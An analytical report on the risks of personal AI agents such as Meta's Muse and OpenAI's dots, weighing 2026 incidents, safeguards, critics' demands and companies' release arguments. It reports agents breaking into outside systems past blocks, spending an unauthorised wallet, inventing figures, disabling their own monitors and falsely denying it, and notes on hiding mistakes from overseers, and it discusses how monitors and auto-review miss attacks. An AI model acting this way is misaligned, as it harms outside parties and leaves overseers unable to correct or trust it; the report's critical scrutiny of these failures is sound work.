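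The rest of the evidence is more relevant to dots. OpenAI found that its product harness and instructions could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack outside infrastructure. If a hundredfold reduction applied evenly to the 1,200 agents in the channel, about 12 would be left. Those 12 would have had much less help from one another, but the agents were sharing what they found, so one success could have been enough to let in the rest.

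Auto-review would have had to stop those that remained. Flagging "most" dangerous actions is better than it sounds, because a break-in takes many steps. If the reviewer caught 80% of dangerous actions, each independently, an attack that needed ten of them would succeed about once in 10 million tries. In practice the misses wouldn't be independent, since an argument that gets past the reviewer once will probably get past it again. These agents would also try thousands of things. But auto-review halts the work after repeated refusals.

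OpenAI also says that its monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but that claim is about the system it was running in late August, not the safeguards it had in July. OpenAI had also used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this behaviour when it went back over the records, so they would naturally do well on this case.

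An alert only helps if somebody acts on it. OpenAI's staff got an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and let the exercises continue. The company has since changed its rules so that staff should respond to the most severe alerts by pausing the activity, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This change may matter more than any improvement to the monitor.

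The evidence suggests that the product safeguards would have made the breach much less likely, but preliminary experiments on past records can't support the stronger claim that they "would have prevented" it. OpenAI is more cautious when it addresses its customers. Its guide for developers, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that an agent may already have completed an action by the time monitoring flags it, and that stopping the agent doesn't undo what it has done.

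The breach is better evidence about OpenAI than about how often a dot will misbehave, since the model, the task and the safeguards were all different. OpenAI had the safeguards but left them off for some of its most capable agents and missed the early signs, and it is also the company that has to notice when something goes wrong with dots.

### Ordinary tasks, other people's systems

OpenAI's agents have broken into systems during ordinary research as well as during hacking exercises. AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* lists a case from 18 June 2026 in which an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines and Australia's Medicare statistics website repeatedly blocked it. The agent got past the blocks, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. Australian officials are not aware of the agent accessing any personal Medicare information.

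OpenAI didn't notify the Australian government until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), in the magazine Information Age. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and the government is now planning stricter rules. The delay of about three months seems more serious than the damage. A government that doesn't know about an intrusion can't check what the intruder read or fix the weakness it used, and other intruders could have used that weakness during those months.

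In another case, starting in mid-May, OpenAI's agents made over 15,000 edits to a German-language programming wiki, which they were using as a message board. A group of outside researchers documented the edits, and Reuters reported that OpenAI had known about them for weeks without disclosing them. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company explaining that the episode was "similar to the ones we'd shared". That is a weak reason for not telling the public that agents had taken over somebody else's website, though it might justify leaving the episode out of a research paper.

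Other developers besides OpenAI have had such cases. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Irregular, a contractor that helps run safety tests, had mistakenly given a Meta model access to the internet during testing. Anthropic said the same mistake by Irregular led to three cases in which Anthropic's models hacked outside companies. Irregular says it has fixed the problem and is developing new standards for such tests.

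### OpenAI's published reports

After the wiki affair, OpenAI set up a voluntary system for reporting misalignment, its term for a model pursuing aims or taking actions that its developers didn't intend. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first six reports in mid-September. By 16 October there were 19, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The table lists ten of them.

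| What the model did | Did it affect anyone outside OpenAI? |
|---|---|
| Left itself notes saying that it need not be subservient to users (27 times) | No |
| Left itself notes about hiding mistakes from the person overseeing it ("many" times) | No |
| Used exposed login details without permission, then invented the earnings figures it had failed to find | Probably |
| Uploaded a file so that it could cite it as a source | Unclear |
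| Used an internal software store as a message board | Not by itself |
| Put files on public websites to share them with other agents | Yes |
| Downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had blocked it | Yes |
| Made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that testers hadn't given it | Yes |
| Got into an organisation's internal systems and changed them while looking up public data | Yes |
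| Tried to submit false reports while acting as an automated grader | No |

The 19 reports describe kinds of behaviour more than single events. One covers 27 occurrences and another covers "many", so things went wrong more than 19 times. OpenAI also decides which cases to publish.

In the hospital and cryptocurrency cases, the model's written reasoning shows that it had noticed the problem. It questioned several times whether downloading the hospital data was ethical, then went ahead. It also considered whether it was allowed to spend the cryptocurrency, and decided that the funds were "effectively abandoned". A rule telling an agent to stop when it has doubts wouldn't be enough for a model that can reason them away. This is a good reason for a separate reviewer that never reads the agent's arguments, as in Anthropic's auto mode.

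Training may have encouraged some of this. An automated grader marked some of the hospital agent's answers correct and others incorrect, but did not consistently flag how the agent had got them. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, has argued that a scoring program rewards any cheat it misses, which makes that cheat more likely next time. OpenAI says it has improved its grading, cut models off from the live internet during training and testing, and extended its monitoring to all of that work.

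### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

On 20 October, OpenAI described two incidents that were closer to ordinary use because the agents were doing routine programming for its staff. On 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off automatic alerts to the security team while repairing a testing system. Earlier, when it was searching old messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, someone had told it not to send any, and it treated that as a reason to stop the alerts too. In the other case, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed a program's monitor while moving the program, to match an example it was copying. It then told the user that it hadn't.

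ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to keep the monitoring and took routine instructions as permission to weaken it. Anthropic's classifier made a similar mistake about consent in most of the cases it missed.

OpenAI suggested that this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents pushed too hard to finish the job and weren't trying to escape oversight, but said it had no satisfying explanation yet. The Slack case fits the benign reading quite well. The false denial is harder to explain this way, though language models also make false statements about their own work when nothing is at stake. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

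For safety, the agents' motives matter less than their ability to remove a monitor, because removing one by accident leaves the same gap as removing it on purpose. These two cases are a strong argument for Meta's design, which keeps Muse's safety services where the agent can't change them. They also slightly weaken OpenAI's reply about Hugging Face, because that reply depends on the assumption that the monitoring would have stayed on.

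### The missing count

Customers cannot work out from these incidents how likely an agent is to go wrong. That would require dividing the number of failures by the number of actions, and the public has neither figure.

The same number of news stories could reflect very different failure rates. Suppose a million people actively use Muse, each person's agent takes ten consequential actions a day, and five serious mistakes make the news each month. If those were the only serious mistakes, the failure rate would be one in 60 million actions, which would be excellent. If only one in a thousand mistakes made the news, the rate would be one in 60,000, and about 167 people would have a serious problem every day.

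Meta and OpenAI should be able to report fairly easily how often their agents do something that matters, because the Sentinel and auto-review are already in place.

The number of failures is harder to establish, because even the developers find out late. The four cases that OpenAI added in mid-October all dated from June, and the company didn't learn of three of them until August or September. Most of the 19 cases happened in May or June. That could be because the changes OpenAI made after July worked, or because the company has searched the records from then most thoroughly. If the delay is similar for later incidents, some from October would only be coming to light now.

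OpenAI reports voluntarily, and Tyler Johnston, founder of a watchdog called the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the US wouldn't cover events like the wiki takeover. A useful report would also need records as well as a description of what happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that investigators have access to the agent's activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools it used. In Robb's case, those records would show what Muse asked him and what he answered. Meta has them, and unless it has to show them to someone else, the public has only Meta's account and Robb's to go on.

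## Who is calling for caution, and what do they want?

The people calling for caution have different concerns and demands. Security specialists want agents to have little access and do low-risk work. Privacy and child-safety campaigners object to what agents record, including information about people who never signed up to use them. Some AI researchers think nobody should build fully autonomous agents, and more than 1,300 employees of AI companies want the US government to help develop ways to slow AI development. Most of these demands would allow Muse and dots to stay on sale, although the security agencies' advice, taken literally, would limit them to very few tasks.

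### Little access and dull work

Six government cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US released joint guidance on AI agents on 1 May 2026, according to CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies involved. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), tells organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

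A household inbox would fail that test because it holds bank statements and letters from the doctor. The agencies were writing for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, so Meta and OpenAI haven't ignored their instructions by selling agents to families. But a family has no security team, and it's hard to see why it should be less careful with its data than a power company.

The agencies mainly argue that an agent's privileges limit the damage it can do, whatever the cause. They describe an organisation that gives a purchasing agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker who takes over a minor tool that the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent did it all. Taking away the agent's power to approve payments would protect the money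 even if nobody fixes prompt injection.

Among other things, the agencies want organisations to:

- give each agent the minimum access it needs, with credentials that expire when the job ends;
- require a person's approval for actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse;
- have the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval;
- widen an agent's access and autonomy in stages, and narrow them again after failures;
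- bring in outsiders for regular reviews.

Dots only partly meet the demand that people decide which actions need approval, because the model judges whether an action falls under OpenAI's confirmation policy.

The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent. For example, a household could pay its water bill by direct debit, and no malicious email could redirect the money.

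An agent restricted to low-risk, non-sensitive work can't do what people want it for, which is the obvious objection to such restrictions. Hed Kovetz, a cyber security expert quoted in CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, would love help with email, shopping and bills, but doesn't trust Muse or dots with email accounts, bank details or health records. He thinks the companies rushed these products to market without enough security, and he advises people to be careful about what they share.

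The agencies present their limits as temporary, to last until security practices, testing methods and standards mature. But they have published no threshold for maturity, so OpenAI could argue that its 16,600 failed attack emails show dots are ready, and there would be no set standard for judging that claim.

Gartner went further in late 2025, writing that companies' security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", as TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers* reported. The advice covered browsers with a built-in agent, such as OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. Palo Alto Networks, which sells its own browser as the safe alternative, still cited it in March in *Prisma Browser* (2026). Gartner doesn't appear to have withdrawn or revised the advice since. The advice predates Muse and dots, but a dot also uses a browser and reads pages that an attacker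 could have written.

Security Boulevard's *Gartner's AI Browser Ban* (2025) calls a blanket ban futile because the technology is already widespread in the workplace. This is a good argument that a ban would be hard to enforce, since staff who find agents useful may run them on their own laptops, where the security team can't monitor them. But it isn't evidence that the browsers are safe, and a company that can enforce a ban may still be right to impose one on staff who handle payments.

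### What an agent writes down about other people

Meta's Muse agent may be keeping notes on people who never signed up for it, such as a user's plumber. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) describes internal instructions that tell Muse to update files every hour on its user and on people who come up in the user's chats, messages and emails. The files cover how people met, their shared interests and their disputes. Muse also infers goals that users haven't mentioned and records which kinds of prompt work on them. One example in the instructions is "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM."

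Meta did not dispute these findings. A spokesperson told TIME that Muse remembers what matters to its user, including information about others that the user chooses to share. *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reports that non-users, such as the plumber, cannot opt out. TIME put the number of Muse users at 4 million in early October. If each user's agent kept notes on 50 people, there would be 200 million sets of notes, and some people would appear in dozens of them.

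Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the US campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), objects partly to the word "agent". In EPIC's *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, Schroeder warns that the word may suggest a duty to act in the user's best interest, which is far from the reality. Meta plans to charge businesses when Muse helps them complete a sale, so a record of when someone is easiest to persuade could be worth money to Meta. Meta says it doesn't share Muse's data with its advertising system, but that assurance may not cover using the data to earn sales fees.

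Two other reports add less. *Meta's Muse AI collects private user data* (Hutchinson, 2026) relays a Wired story in which security researchers found Muse extracting information about users' contacts, which fits TIME's account. *Meta Muse Ranks Second in AI App Data Collection Comparison* (Ofonagoro, 2026) covers a comparison by Surfshark, a company that sells privacy software. Muse's disclosures list 31 types of data, the second most of the AI apps compared. But a count of types doesn't show how much data an app collects or what its developer does with it.

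Meta has a reasonable defence. The plumber's emails were already in the household's inbox, and a human assistant would remember him too. Each user's files stay on a separate virtual machine, and users can read them, which is how TIME examined the instructions. Meta also plans to offer encryption that would keep out even its own staff, though this wasn't available in October.

This defence works better for storing messages than for drawing conclusions from them. A family's quarrel with a neighbour might be scattered over forty old emails that nobody will reread. Once Muse has summarised it on one page, anyone who gets into the account can read it all in a minute. Muse also sends general lessons back to Meta with names removed, such as when nudges work best.

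Another weak point is that when users tell Muse to forget something, the original message may stay in the chat, and Muse is instructed not to point this out. Keeping old messages is normal for a messaging app, but instructing the agent not to mention it is much harder to justify.

Meta markets Muse to adults, but TechRadar's *Is Mark Zuckerberg's cute new AI assistant a surveillance trap?* reports that experts and child-safety campaigners see severe risks for children in its toy-like design, always-on microphones and ambient recording. They also worry about Muse Charm, a planned keychain companion for which Meta hadn't given a release date by mid-November. These are warnings about what could happen, not reports of harm. But an age limit controls only who can open an account, so it doesn't stop a microphone in a kitchen from recording a young child.

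An opt-out for non-users would be awkward to build, because Muse would have to keep a plumber's name on a list to leave him out. Limiting what an agent may record about anyone except its user would be simpler. A household needs a plumber's phone number and prices, but not a note about his divorce.

### Should anyone build a fully autonomous agent?

In February 2025, four researchers at Hugging Face argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) that nobody should build the most autonomous kind of agent. They rank agents by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the program only displays the model's output. At the next level, the model picks between paths that a developer has written. Above that, it chooses which tools to use, and one level higher, it decides whether to keep going. At the highest level, it writes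 and runs new code. They call an agent fully autonomous if it can do so beyond limits set in advance.

Mitchell and colleagues considered how 14 things people value would fare as people hand over more control to AI agents. They expect both benefits and risks to grow for five of them, including efficiency, but mark only the risks as growing for the other nine, including safety, security and privacy.

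Full autonomy adds a further risk because an agent that writes its own code may act in ways that no developer thought to block. At lower levels of autonomy, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. Mitchell and colleagues found no clear benefit of full autonomy to weigh against this risk, so they conclude that developers should not build fully autonomous agents. They accept semi-autonomous agents, and ask for agreed levels of autonomy, reliable ways for people to override an agent, and methods of verifying that it stays within its limits.

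Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers wrongly showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

Supporters of full autonomy, as Mitchell and colleagues describe them, hope that very capable autonomous systems will help with problems such as climate change and hunger. A more practical difficulty is that agents now commonly write and run code. Codex and Claude Code are built to do this, and Muse writes its own tools. Whether Muse counts as fully autonomous depends on the limits set in advance. Meta's isolated cell and the Sentinel are such limits, so on paper Muse falls short of the highest level of autonomy. The agents in OpenAI's hacking exercises also fell short of that level until they found a way onto the internet.

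Mitchell and colleagues' scale also leaves out whether an agent asks before it acts, which matters to a household. An agent that uses only tools its developer wrote, but pays bills all day without asking anyone, would be at the highest level of Feng and colleagues' scale. Mitchell and colleagues would call it semi-autonomous, so a ban on full autonomy as they define it wouldn't cover it, however much harm it could do a family.

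### Losing control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It recommends no policies, but it separates two worries about agents.

One concern is that agents fail in ordinary ways, by making things up or writing faulty code. Because an agent acts on its mistakes, people have less chance to step in before those mistakes cause harm. Bengio and colleagues found that existing techniques reduce failures, but not enough for many high-stakes uses.

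The other worry is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. The report chaired by Yoshua Bengio concluded that current systems couldn't do this. How dangerous a future system would be depends partly on where people deploy it, including how important the surrounding systems are, what it can reach, and what it has permission to do. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*, Bengio made the general point that more autonomy "means less oversight".

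Their evidence stops before December 2025, and some of it is out of date. They wrote that agents reliably failed at longer tasks and lost track of their progress. By July, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were sharing a channel and working for days on how to cheat. That wasn't loss of control in their sense, because OpenAI could still shut the agents down once it understood what was happening. But one of their reasons for thinking current systems were safe in this respect was that agents couldn't work for long, and that reason is now much weaker.

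A sceptic can fairly reply that most of the evidence comes from laboratories. Bengio and colleagues themselves note that models trying to undermine oversight in experiments typically failed in basic ways or got caught. They also think no one can yet reliably tell whether such behaviour will grow into something worse.

### The staff who want a way to slow down

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signers the next day (thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

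The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worried that AI companies might soon automate their own research, which could speed up progress by an unpredictable amount. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the tools as a way to slow down if that ever becomes necessary. The signers did not ask for an immediate pause, and they were not writing about personal agents (Muse came out six weeks later).

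Some of these people run AI companies, but competition makes it hard for them to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. A company falls behind if it slows down while its rivals continue, and gets ahead if it continues while they slow down, so each has a reason to continue even if all of them would prefer a slower pace. An agreement could change that, but only if each company could check that the others were keeping to it.

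The July breach seems to have made calls for caution more persuasive. Axios reports that the agents had hacked a second company, Modal Labs, and that OpenAI paused its model training. Sam Altman said afterwards that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, which committed them to nothing, although Amodei has since made more specific proposals. Both companies launched personal agents within three months. Wanting to slow automated research is consistent with thinking that a dot is safe to sell, but the endorsements aren't evidence that either company is being careful with its products.

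### Fears about now and fears about later

Evidence about today's products may have little bearing on more capable systems, and vice versa. Muse didn't need advanced capabilities to give a stranger Matt Robb's address. A better model might well have checked with him first, so this kind of mistake could become rarer as models improve, while loss of control becomes a more serious possibility.

An agent can improve on one of these concerns while getting worse on the other. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made far fewer harmful mistakes than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's workplace tests, but it carried out unsanctioned attacks more often in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations. Those results should please someone worried about the household's bank statements more than someone worried about agents that pursue a goal past the limits people set. For the same reason, dots' perfect record against malicious emails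 doesn't address Bengio's concern, and a hacking exercise is poor evidence about whether a dot will pay a false invoice.

Narrow permissions make sense under either fear. A household that connects its bank account gives access to a product, and the company can later change the model inside it, as OpenAI has done with dots. A family that connected its accounts in September 2026 may still have them connected when a much more capable model replaces the original, and few people will go back to reconsider what they allowed. Unlike narrow permissions, letting non-users opt out would do nothing about loss of control, and tools for pacing AI research would not have helped Robb.

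### Ordinary security and the cost of waiting

The cyber agencies also make much of the case against alarm. They write that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems, and that organisations should manage them within their existing security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. Familiar methods such as limited access, several layers of defence and constant monitoring still apply. Companies already manage unreliable staff this way, rather than waiting to hire people who can't be fooled. An accounts clerk can fall for a fake invoice, so the company caps what one clerk can pay and requires a second signature for large sums.

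*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lends some support to the view that the problem is partly developers' failure to consistently use the protections they already have. It lists numerous guardrails for designing, testing and monitoring agents, but describes a field that generally lacks transparency and standard safety practices and has a growing number of incidents.

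This view is convincing for a bank or a hospital with a security department, but less so for a family, which can't work through dozens of recommended practices or give its agent a cryptographic identity and depends on what Meta or OpenAI has built in. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also accept that agents are harder to secure than traditional systems, and that rules designed for people don't always work for agents.

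Others stress that delay has drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues warn that governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and that restricting AI in critical settings may reduce its benefits. The losses from delay are easy to overlook because they are spread thinly across many people. If an agent saved each of 10 million households an hour a month, a year's delay would lose them 120 million hours in total. Some people would lose much more. Someone too ill to keep up with paperwork may already be paying late fees, and Mitchell and colleagues mention an agent that could guide a blind person on busy staircases.

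But that sum compares a full agent with no agent at all, which is not the choice most critics propose. An agent that finds the bills, prepares the payments and waits for approval would save most of the hour. The loss from delay is therefore a strong argument against a blanket ban like Gartner's, but a weak one against narrow permissions and approval for payments.

### What the companies already do

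The demands in the table range from advice for individual users to a halt on one kind of agent. The table compares them with what the companies were doing by early December 2026, except for the reports on non-users' data, which date from October.

| Demand | Who wants it | Do the companies meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Share little with an agent | Security experts such as Hed Kovetz | Users decide, since they choose what to connect |
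| Use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive work | Cyber agencies | No. Companies sell personal agents to handle email, accounts and payments |
| Require approval for high-impact actions | Cyber agencies | Partly. Muse asks before sending email or buying things. Dots need approval for each Wallet purchase, but the model judges many other cases |
| Widen access in stages | Cyber agencies | Partly. OpenAI added Wallet purchases and stored passwords two months after launch. Muse could use email and accounts from the start |
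| Block AI browsers at work | Gartner | No. OpenAI now turns dots on by default for Enterprise customers |
| Let non-users keep their details out | Privacy critics of Muse | No |
| Protect children | Child-safety campaigners | Partly. Muse and dots are for adults, but Muse's microphones can pick up anyone nearby |
| Have outsiders test and review agents | Cyber agencies | Partly. Outside organisations tested the model behind dots, and Meta pays people who report flaws in Muse |
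| Develop tools for pacing AI development | Staff of AI companies | OpenAI and Anthropic support the idea |
| Build no fully autonomous agents | Researchers at Hugging Face | Arguable. Muse, Codex and Claude Code write and run their own code, normally within limits the companies set |

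## What reasons do companies give for releasing agents now, and are they good ones?

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The next day, OpenAI launched dots, which runs on the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

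One reading of the cancellation is that OpenAI has a safety bar and enforces it. The company gave up a valuable model on the eve of its annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. People had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help, which is what dots are for (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, thinks OpenAI deserves a fair bit of credit. The announcement doesn't look like a stunt to make the model sound powerful, because OpenAI confirmed the decision only after The Wall Street Journal had reported it, and Jackson points to signs that investors were already reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

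Commercial pressure may instead have set the launch date for dots. Muse had been out for three weeks, the conference was the obvious place to respond to it, and OpenAI was still working on known vulnerabilities when it launched dots. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra didn't delay the launch, because dots could run on the older model.

Both readings may be right, because OpenAI made one decision about a model and another about a product. To judge between them, outsiders would need to know the passing threshold, whether OpenAI set it before running the tests, and how both models scored. The first reading looks more plausible if GPT-6 Astra passed easily and its successor failed badly, and the second if GPT-6 Astra barely passed or OpenAI picked the threshold after seeing the scores.

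OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra fifty days after withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it calls the model "our new frontier model for your hardest projects". Mowshowitz (2026) went through the card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

| Model | What OpenAI reported | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but harder to monitor | Released it in early September and used it for dots |
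| GPT-6.1 Astra | More deceptive than earlier models, and more willing to exceed its instructions | Withheld it |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports | Released it in November |

GPT-6.1 Astra failed partly because it did not always tell people what it had and hadn't done, and leaving out known obstacles looks like a milder version of that fault. OpenAI's release standard seems to allow a new model to be somewhat less honest than the last, and the public can't tell how much less. OpenAI did at least include the problem among the main points of its system card.

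On balance, I think OpenAI has a real standard that models must meet before release. Meeting it is little evidence that dots were ready, because a dot is a model plus an inbox, a set of logins and possibly a payment card.

Jain also explained that the bar is hard to set because it means finding "the right line between staying within scope, but also avoiding laziness" (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). If the insurer's website rejects the household's password, a lazy agent gives up and the insurance lapses. A persistent agent might search old emails for another password or reset the login without asking. Companies can sell persistence more easily than restraint because customers notice an unpaid bill straight away.

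### Are agents useful enough to justify the risk?

On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI promises that the model can take on "many time-consuming life tasks for you, faster than you can". In one test behind this claim, a set of website tasks called Mind2Web, Astra with an improved harness finished tasks 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a real improvement on the previous agent, but it doesn't show how much time a household would save.

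Programmers have used agents the longest, and two studies from 2026 measured what they gained. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, 2026, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*).

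At the top of that range, programmers' activity was 2.8 times as high but they released only 1.3 times as much, so each release took more than twice the activity. The two studies are consistent because a pull request is only partway to a release. People still have to review the code, test it and decide whether customers want it. Staff told to double their output can also split one change into two pull requests.

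The same gap could appear at home. A dot may make five suggestions a day, but the family gains only from the ones that lead to a refund or a bill paid on time, and reading the others takes time. I'd still expect more of an agent's activity to turn into benefit at home than in software, because paying a water bill completes the job, while new code still has to pass review by colleagues and win over customers. The number of accounts or actions can't confirm this. Companies would need to measure hours saved, late fees avoided and money recovered, minus the time and money lost to mistakes.

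The companies' best argument for a general release is that agents are useful and a trial with 10,000 people helps only those people. But this argument covers only the benefits to customers. The buyer who drove to Matt Robb's building after Muse gave out the address, for example, got nothing from Muse. The companies' interests also differ from their customers'. Mark Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn more per user than Meta's other apps, so Meta would have reason to launch it even if it saved people very little time.

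### Learning from real use

OpenAI's main safety argument for releasing products early is iterative deployment: releasing systems in stages to learn from real use and correct faults. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two views of how AI will develop. In the first, dangerous AI arrives in one sudden jump, so developers should treat today's systems with outsized caution as practice. OpenAI took this approach in 2019, when it initially held back its GPT-2 model. In the second, AI improves step by step, so developers learn from each system how to make the next one safe, and society gets time to adapt. OpenAI now expects this gradual progress and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

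There is some evidence for this. OpenAI built one set of safety tests from real conversations that its existing models had handled badly, and it based Astra's monitoring for customers on what it had learned from running the model internally. Agents in real homes can also go wrong in ways a tester might not think to check, such as inviting the buyer of a keyboard round while the owner is out.

A general release is much better than a limited trial only at revealing very rare faults. If each person's agent does ten tasks a day, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 tasks will show up about once a day in a trial with 10,000 people, so engineers could find it within a week. In a release to 10 million people, the same fault would affect about 1,000 of them every day, and engineers would learn almost nothing new from the thousandth case. But if a fault occurs once in 100 million tasks, the trial would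 take nearly three years to produce one case, while the general release would produce about one a day.

Very rare faults matter if they are severe, and some kinds of attack may appear only after a general release, because criminals have little reason to design an attack on a product that 10,000 people use. But waiting for criminals to attack is a painful way to learn, and companies can learn about many attacks sooner by paying outsiders to look for them, as Meta does.

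The argument also depends on the company noticing the faults. OpenAI didn't learn of some of its agents' June break-ins until August or September, although it had the records. A family that pays a false invoice may never connect it to the agent. A company could therefore learn more from a smaller group that reports problems carefully than from millions of people who don't.

Finally, releasing in stages helps only if what happens at one stage can delay the next. GPT-6 Astra went first to selected organisations, and Axios reported that ordinary paying customers would get it "in the coming days". According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), the head start was meant to let businesses fix weaknesses in their own systems. That is sensible, but a few days is too short to find out whether an agent slowly oversteps its permissions. Dots was available to a smaller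 group for about two months, which is better, though computing costs seem to have determined when that stage ended.

After a trial among its own staff, Meta made Muse available to anyone in the US or Canada. Iterative deployment is a poor defence of that launch, because OpenAI's statement of the principle allows for limiting a risky system to trusted users. Kobie notes that Anthropic did this by offering its model Claude Mythos only to approved organisations.

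### Safer than the model before

OpenAI also argues that its new models behave better than the ones they replace. GPT-6 Astra made far fewer harmful mistakes than GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's workplace tests. When OpenAI tested the models with tricks designed to get help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the older model is already on sale, holding back the better-behaved one leaves customers with more risk.

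This argument supports upgrading existing products much better than it supports launching new ones. A programmer whose agent switches from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is probably safer after the switch. But most of the people who signed up for a personal agent in the autumn of 2026 had no agent in their inbox before, so even a much improved model added risk for them.

Companies also tend to give better models more to do. If a new model goes wrong a fifth as often as the old one but handles ten times as many payments, the total number of wrong payments doubles. OpenAI's December release of dots came with shopping and stored passwords, so the extra access has already offset part of the improvement. Customers may still benefit overall, but the change doesn't reduce their risk.

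Newer models aren't reliably safer, either. GPT-6.1 Astra was less safe than its predecessor. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra less resistant to jailbreaks, which the company partly corrected, and better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. It also showed more signs of knowing it was being tested. Mowshowitz argues that unchanged scores are therefore bad news, since a model that recognises more of its tests should score better even if its behaviour elsewhere stays the same. I find this plausible, but it depends on models behaving better when they suspect a test, and the UK AI Security Institute couldn't establish how such suspicion affected Astra.

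Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a caution to the system card, conceding that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

### When attacks are too much trouble

OpenAI said it released dots with known vulnerabilities because the remaining attacks take a lot of work and are often hard to reproduce.

The existence of vulnerabilities isn't enough reason to dismiss this argument. Every web browser and banking app has flaws, yet companies keep offering them. Thieves care about what an attack costs and what it brings in. Suppose an attack on a dot takes two weeks of skilled work, worth $10,000, and gets $3,000 out of one household's account. The thief would lose $7,000. But if the same attack then works on 1,000 other households, it brings in another $3 million. An attack that is easy to repeat would therefore be disastrous even if it was hard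 to invent, so the most reassuring part of OpenAI's statement is that attacks were often hard to reproduce.

The calculation also depends on who the victim is. A company's finance director may have access to millions of dollars, so an attacker could reasonably spend months targeting that one person. OpenAI's argument is therefore stronger for ordinary households than for businesses, but dots have been on by default for Enterprise customers since December. Large firms have security staff who can help, but only if they know the dots are there.

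Attacks may also become easier. OpenAI says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them without a person guiding each step. It restricts the most advanced of these abilities to vetted users. But if OpenAI expects AI to make hacking much easier, it can't assume that an attack on a dot will always take a skilled person two weeks.

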